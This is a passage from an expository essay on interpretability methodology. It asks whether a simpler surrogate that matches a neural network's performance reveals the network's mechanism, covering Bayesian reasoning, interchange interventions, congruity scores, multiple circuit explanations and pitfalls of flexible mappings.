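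Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). He still held his main point in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), where he wrote that infinitely many mechanisms compute the same input-output function and added, "It is time we stopped fooling ourselves." He proposed to predict behaviour by asking what would be optimal in a person's environment. Two reviewers, an economist and a cognitive psychologist, objected that this didn't avoid the problem, because Anderson still had to assume limits on memory and processing, and those are claims about mechanisms.

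A recent mathematical result supports Anderson's claim about behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs a recurrent network and a feed-forward one with identical input-output behaviour at a chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell the two apart, however many are run. Recording one internal unit gives 20 to 1 odds in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. However, the paper also describes networks in which partial recordings leave some of the mechanism undetermined.

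Anderson doubted that physiology would provide such direct evidence about the brain any time soon. His doubt doesn't apply to artificial networks, because researchers can record and change every activation in them. Multiple realizability doesn't make internal evidence irrelevant either. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, point out that chess can be played with coconuts, but the identical shape of the pawns in an ordinary game would still give a useful clue to someone trying to learn the rules by watching.

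### A match as evidence

A match that doesn't prove a shared mechanism can still make one more likely. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that the original relies on the surrogate's simple mechanism. If it does, the chance of a match is 0.95. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.5. After a match, the probability of the simple mechanism is

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.285 / 0.635 = 0.45

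In 1,000 such cases, the original would use the simple mechanism in 300, and 285 of those would produce a match. It would not use the simple mechanism in the other 700, but 350 of those would still produce a match. So the original would use the simple mechanism in 285 of the 635 cases with a match, or about 45%.

The match has raised the probability of the simple mechanism by half, but it is still slightly below 0.5. The researcher then runs a diagnostic test on inputs for which the simple mechanism predicts a distinctive response. The original has a 0.9 chance of giving that response if it uses the simple mechanism and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't.

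| Evidence so far | Probability of the simple mechanism |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Match | 0.45 |
| Match, and the original behaves like the surrogate on the diagnostic test | 0.88 |
| Match, and the original does not behave like the surrogate on the diagnostic test | 0.08 |

The match multiplies the odds of the simple mechanism by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and the diagnostic test multiplies or divides them by 9. A single good test can therefore change the odds more than the match does, whether it supports the simple mechanism or counts against it. In the contour experiment, the researchers had a plausible suspicion about the ResNet, and the results with altered flankers gave them good evidence for that suspicion.

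The calculation treats "the original relies on the simple mechanism" and "it does something else" as the only options. A network can also combine a simple mechanism with others, and a diagnostic test may then give an intermediate result. A researcher has to decide which option includes these mixtures before assigning numbers.

### How likely a match would be anyway

The 0.5 in the example is the chance of a match when the original does not use the simple mechanism. The evidential value of the match depends heavily on it:

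| Chance of a match without the simple mechanism | Probability of the simple mechanism after a match |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 |

Models that work differently are likely to score the same when a task can be solved in many ways. If almost any sensible method scores near 100%, a researcher should expect equal scores whether or not the mechanisms are the same. The close match between uniform and learned attention weights at sorting business from world news is therefore weak evidence about how either model works. A match on the visual anagrams would be far more informative, because the designers made both pictures in each pair from the same pieces.

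It is not hard to produce networks that perform equally well but differ internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of networks with different training histories went through a further period of shared training. Of 20 pairs, 16 met a preset standard for equal performance, but the networks in those pairs still differed in their internal representations and disagreed on 3.06% of individual predictions. Different representations don't always mean different mechanisms.

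Researchers make a match more likely, whatever the original model's mechanism, when they choose the closest n-gram rule after the fact, as Nguyen did, or fit a surrogate to the original's outputs. Models with different mechanisms are less likely to match in detail, such as by making the same errors, than to have the same overall accuracy.

Researchers can't get this number directly from an experiment, and they may reasonably choose different values. They could estimate it roughly by building networks with several known mechanisms, as Sun and Toneva did, and counting how many score as well as the surrogate.

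### When the surrogate falls short

A surrogate without X that scores worse than the original does not prove that the task requires X. Researchers would have to rule out every model without X, and they have tried only one, which might have been too small or poorly trained.

This happened with the same-different problems, which seemed to require feedback until a larger network without feedback did well on them. Farahat and colleagues guarded against the same mistake by also testing wider versions of their small-patch networks.

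In the imagined 1,000 cases, the possibility of poor training makes a shortfall weaker evidence against the simple mechanism. If training always works, a shortfall occurs in 15 of the 300 cases with the simple mechanism and 350 of the 700 without it, so observing one reduces the probability of the simple mechanism from 0.3 to 0.04. If training instead goes wrong 30% of the time, whatever the original does, and a badly trained surrogate never matches, a shortfall reduces the probability only to 0.18. A match still raises it to 0.45, because poor training makes matches rarer by the same proportion in both groups.

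Blaming the training is therefore often reasonable, but it can also protect a favourite hypothesis from contrary evidence. Guest and Martin point to adversarial images, such as a photograph of a panda with imperceptible changes that make a network label it a gibbon. Researchers who treat a network's successes as evidence that it resembles human vision tend to blame such failures on its training or design. If they count every match as evidence of a shared mechanism and excuse every failure, no result could count against that hypothesis. They can avoid this by deciding beforehand how much training and how many surrogate sizes would make a fair trial, and then accepting the result.

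### The appeal to simplicity

When two accounts fit the same scores, many researchers prefer the simpler one, with good reason. If the original model's success was the only evidence that it uses a complex mechanism, and a simpler model does as well without that mechanism, there is no longer any reason to assume it. Simple accounts are also easier to refute. The claim that a classifier adds up evidence from 33-pixel patches rules out many results that "it somehow uses the whole picture" would allow, so it deserves more credit when its predictions come true.

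Another argument comes from statistics. Gamboa explains that when data contain random error, overly complex models fit better than the model that generated the data, because they also fit the error. They are then unlikely to fit new data well. Methods for choosing between models therefore balance fit against complexity, although different methods often select different models.

This justifies caution about elaborate theories with many adjustable parts, but it gives only limited support to a simple account of a trained network. The original network is large whichever account is true, and researchers are trying to find out what it does with its existing weights, not choosing how complex to make it.

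Training provides a more direct reason to expect simple mechanisms. Simple surrogates describe both image classifiers and language models best early in training, and networks often learn shortcuts. If training tends to find simple solutions first, we should give a simple surrogate that performs well a starting probability higher than 0.3. But the networks that Nakkiran and colleagues studied kept the simple part and added to it, so this is a reason to expect that the original contains the simple mechanism, though it may contain others too.

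A simple surrogate also isn't necessarily the simplest thing for the original to learn. A BagNet ignores relations between distant parts of an image because its designers built it that way. To behave like one, a ResNet-50 would have to learn to disable most of its connections between neighbouring positions, which ordinary training doesn't reward.

"Simple" can mean easy to describe, small to store or quick to learn, and these often conflict. A program could add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 by looking up the answer in a table. Each calculation would take one step, but the table would need a million entries. A program that carries digits takes more steps but needs far less storage. An n-gram model is simple in the same way as the table. Its rule fits on one line, but it depends on counts for a vast number of sequences, and some grammar might be easier for a network with limited capacity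 to learn.

What counts as simple also depends on what training penalises. Olah's transcoder learned its shortcut because it was trained with a penalty on active features, which the original's training did not include. A surrogate's simplicity is evidence about how the original works only to the extent that both were trained under the same pressures.

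## How to test whether two models share a mechanism

Equal performance does not show how the original model works, so researchers ran a further test in most of the main cases. The table lists what each simpler model lacked, what it matched, and what the further test showed about the original.

| Surrogate and original | What the surrogate lacks | What matched | Further test | Result for the original |
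|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 and ResNet-50, photographs | Relations between distant parts | Score, nearly | Pictures made from the same pieces in a different order | Uses the arrangement more than BagNets do, but fails on most pairs |
| BagNet-33 and ResNet-50, contours | Joining up lines across the picture | Score, roughly | Short segments with loose ends around closed lines too | Does not depend on the BagNet's cue |
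| Bigram model and children | Grammar | Score | New labels for "who" and "that" in relative clauses | None (the test exposed the surrogate's cue) |
| N-gram rules and Transformers | Grammar and meaning | Outputs | Attention patterns and probes in small networks | Contains patterns suited to counting n-grams |
| Replaced attention weights and LSTM classifiers | The original's placement of attention | Outputs | Shuffled weights | Placement mattered little for film reviews, more for detecting diabetes |
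| Word vectors and Llama-2, places | Processing in context | Decoding, in part | Removing country and word-vector information | Most of the score reflects the country, but some local order remains |
| Word vectors and 25 language models, pain | Processing in context, and behaviour | Decoding, nearly | Adding the pain direction to the activations | The direction changes what the models write |
| Simplified copy and bracket network | Fine distinctions of depth | Outputs, almost exactly | Unfamiliar bracket structures | Still works where the copy fails |
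| Replacement model and language model | The original's MLPs | Outputs, on half of the harder tokens | Switching off features in the original | Effects roughly as the copy predicted |

The match did not settle how the original works in any of these cases, and tests on the original usually narrowed it down further. The contour ResNet and the bracket network could do things that their surrogates could not, while shuffling the attention weights on film reviews largely confirmed what the replaced weights had suggested. The Llama-2 result was somewhere in between. Because the results vary, a researcher who finds a new match can't safely assume any one of these outcomes.

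### Errors and diagnostic inputs

Measuring error consistency is the weakest step beyond a score, because some inputs are hard for models of every kind.

Diagnostic tests, in which researchers first work out what each mechanism would do with an input, are stronger than tests on out-of-distribution inputs chosen without that step, whose results are harder to learn from. For example, if two models respond differently to blurred photographs, their mechanisms probably differ, but the result doesn't show how. If both models fail, the result shows very little.

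Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give an example in which more data of the usual kind can't help. They trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, in which the hue of the ink went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as hue-based labels did.

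The same paper describes a way to choose such tests. A researcher lists the candidate mechanisms that fit the existing data, finds the easiest change for which at least two of them predict different results, makes that change, and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. The process ends when no allowed change would separate the remaining candidates. For the coloured digits, this took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. If the true mechanism was on the list, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the network's result for every allowed change.

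The list of candidates is the weak point, because some networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. Conclusions about that unit could then be wrong without warning. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of these faulty conclusions.

### Swapping an intermediate sum

Some different mechanisms produce the same output as each other on every input, so no input can distinguish them. For example, two networks might both add x, y and z, but one adds x and y first while the other adds y and z first. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change something inside them.

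Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe how to do this in three steps:

1. Write the proposed mechanism as a small algorithm with named intermediate values. Here the algorithm computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z.
2. Choose a place in the network that might hold S.
3. Run the network on two inputs. Copy the activations at that place from the second run into the first, let the first run finish, and compare its output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

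This swap is called an interchange intervention. In the invented example below, the first input is (1, 2, 3) and the second is (2, 6, 9). Without a swap, every network outputs 6 for the first and 17 for the second.

| Sum computed first | Value copied from the second run | Output of the first run after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 2 + 6 = 8 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| y + z | 6 + 9 = 15 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
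| x + z | 2 + 9 = 11 | 11 + 2 = 13 |

Researchers have to choose inputs for a swap as carefully as for a diagnostic test, because networks with different mechanisms can give the same output after a swap. Geiger and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, using the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). If the intermediate sum from the second input replaced the one from the first, a network that adds x and y first would output (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. A network that adds y and z first would output 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12.

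If the network and the algorithm agree after every possible swap, for S and for the place that holds z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The network can still be far more complicated than the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) breaks the simplification into three operations: leaving out units that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, merging groups of units into single variables, and merging ranges of activation into single values.

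Researchers can rarely test every pair of inputs, so they usually report interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output / swaps tested

Unlike a probe, this test can't succeed on activations that the network never uses, because swapping them would leave the output unchanged.

The 2021 study also applied the method to two networks, one based on BERT and the other an LSTM, that judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Both got more than 99% of the training examples right, but on new examples BERT scored 88.5% and the LSTM 46.3%. The swaps showed that BERT partly followed an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results, but showed no sign that the LSTM did.

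### Addition in a trained network

Trained networks seldom store an intermediate value in a single group of units, so many researchers use distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the activations. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the directions until swapping the activations along them changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used this method on a copy of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Up to the fourth of its 12 layers, they could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could swap only the total.

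In between, adding x and y first fitted better than the other two orders, probably because GPT-2 processes y before it has received z. But this order fitted only some of the swaps. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network holds different sums for different inputs, and they built combined accounts that apply one algorithm to some inputs and another to the rest. These accounts become less accurate as they cover more inputs.

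An algorithm that adds all three numbers in one step passed every swap test at every layer. It has no partial sums that could be wrong, so its perfect score is almost no evidence about the mechanism. High accuracy is strong evidence for an algorithm only if its predictions could easily have failed.

Researchers also use swap tests on larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for instance, concludes that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

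### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

A swap test needs a candidate algorithm, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. Sun and Toneva therefore compare two networks directly. They call two explanations interpretively equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all those networks, they estimate equivalence from samples:

1. Make two variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
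2. Measure the distance between variants by how badly a linear formula converts the activations of one into those of the other, in both directions.
3. For each network, check whether one variant is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of the other network.
4. Repeat this n times, and let s be the number of the 2n checks in which the sibling was at least as close.

The result is a score from 0 to 1:

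congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks share a mechanism, a sibling should be closer only about half the time. Ten times out of 20 gives a congruity of 1, 13 times gives 0.7, and 20 times gives 0. Sun and Toneva's intuition, from their conference slides, is that if both networks use the same algorithm, suitable changes to one should make it look like the other.

They first checked the method on 600 networks built from their six hand-coded solutions. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between networks that sort the list in different ways, and 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that look for duplicates. A network that sorts upwards and one that sorts downwards take different steps, but both sort, so whether two networks share a mechanism depends partly on how finely we describe it.

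Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Other researchers had already traced the parts involved and found that the GPT-2 models use one mechanism and the Pythia models another. Congruity was consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, Pythia-160M was more similar to GPT-2 medium than expected, and so was Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. These exceptions are unexplained.

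Sun and Toneva also found Pythia-160M equivalent to Pythia-2.8B on this task, so a researcher could study the small model and apply the findings to the large one. Their result supports this substitution much more strongly than equal scores would. But models in one family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their mechanisms differ. A harder test would compare two models from different families that are known to share a mechanism. The method also still requires some interpretation, because Sun and Toneva relied on the earlier studies to decide which parts they could safely alter.

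They also used congruity to compare tasks. Within GPT-2, identifying parts of speech had a congruity of 0.48 with predicting the next token in general. Its congruity with predicting closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation was significantly higher, which suggests that GPT-2 predicts these tokens mainly from grammar.

### Many explanations for one small network

Competing explanations of a model can all pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every part of it.

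The first step was to look for circuits, which are sub-networks that reproduce the behaviour after the rest of the network is removed. The search found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. On average, the units in each circuit could be consistently labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction and looked for two particular algorithms in the network:

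- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both algorithms compute XOR, but with different intermediate values. For example, when A is 1 and B is 0, both parts of the first algorithm are true, but only one part of the second is. Yet both algorithms passed every swap test, in a total of 159 placements.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

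Large language models might not have this problem, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models. They reply that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear in larger networks. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

### Mappings that fit too much

A swap test requires a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. The mapping is usually linear, as in distributed alignment search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible mapping is allowed, including nonlinear ones, then under a few assumptions any algorithm for a task passes every swap test on any network that solves the task.

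The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some setting of its activations produces each possible output. The mapping can then work like a lookup table that identifies the two inputs and selects whatever activations lead to the output the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences like those about John and Mary, and an algorithm whose one intermediate value records the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm passed all the swap tests on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task.

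One precaution is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to fit it, since in a further experiment the mappings failed on sentences with new names. Another is to repeat the search on copies of the network with random weights, as researchers did with the place probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 copies are enough for a basic test. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

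Allowing only linear mappings also helps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it doesn't solve the problem completely. The paper describes an imagined language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" for singular and plural subjects. One direction in the model's activations separates "man" from "woman", and another controls the verb. The model never uses the first direction to set the second, but a linear mapping can combine them into one diagonal direction.

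Suppose the gender value is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", the number value is −1 for both, and the model outputs "are" when the number value is above zero. Copying the value along the diagonal direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both the gender and number values by 3. The number value becomes 2, so the model outputs "are". A researcher could conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb.

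*Parasite Features* reports finding such false features with linear mappings in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Failing swap tests rules out a mechanism, at least at the place tested, but passing them doesn't prove that the network uses it.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why incompatible explanations can fit the same network. With underspecification, the evidence is too limited to choose between the explanations. This mainly affects methods that only predict, such as probes, and it is also the problem when the only evidence is that two models perform equally well. With overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. This mainly affects methods that intervene. When researchers switch off one part of a network, for example, another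 part may compensate.

The paper proposes that researchers reduce underspecification by restricting the kinds of explanation they allow, for instance to linear mappings or small circuits, and reduce overdetermination by using a richer set of interventions.

A small example shows why the second remedy is needed. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Normally the output always equals X, so a circuit with only A or only B predicts it perfectly. The table shows what happens when X is 0 and a researcher sets one unit to 1.

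| | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units predicts both results. Preferring smaller circuits would have meant discarding this one, the only complete explanation, and it would not have helped choose between the other two, which are symmetric.

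In this example it is obvious which interventions to try. In a large network, redundant routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. If researchers restrict the explanations to linear mappings, they can't treat the linearity of the resulting mechanism as a finding, because they assumed it.

### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only needs to answer the questions researchers ask. Researchers first state those questions, what kinds of explanation they will accept, and how they will measure errors. They can then determine objectively which explanation does best, and if several do equally well, they should report them all instead of picking one. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics,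 where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

This reply works well for someone with a fixed purpose. A BagNet's patch scores are a useful guide to which small squares of a photograph matter to ResNet-50, however ResNet-50 uses them. The reply is less satisfying for someone who wants to know how a model will behave in untested conditions, because explanations that match on the chosen questions can differ on new ones. Dropping the hard questions doesn't narrow down the explanations either, since every explanation that passed before will still pass.
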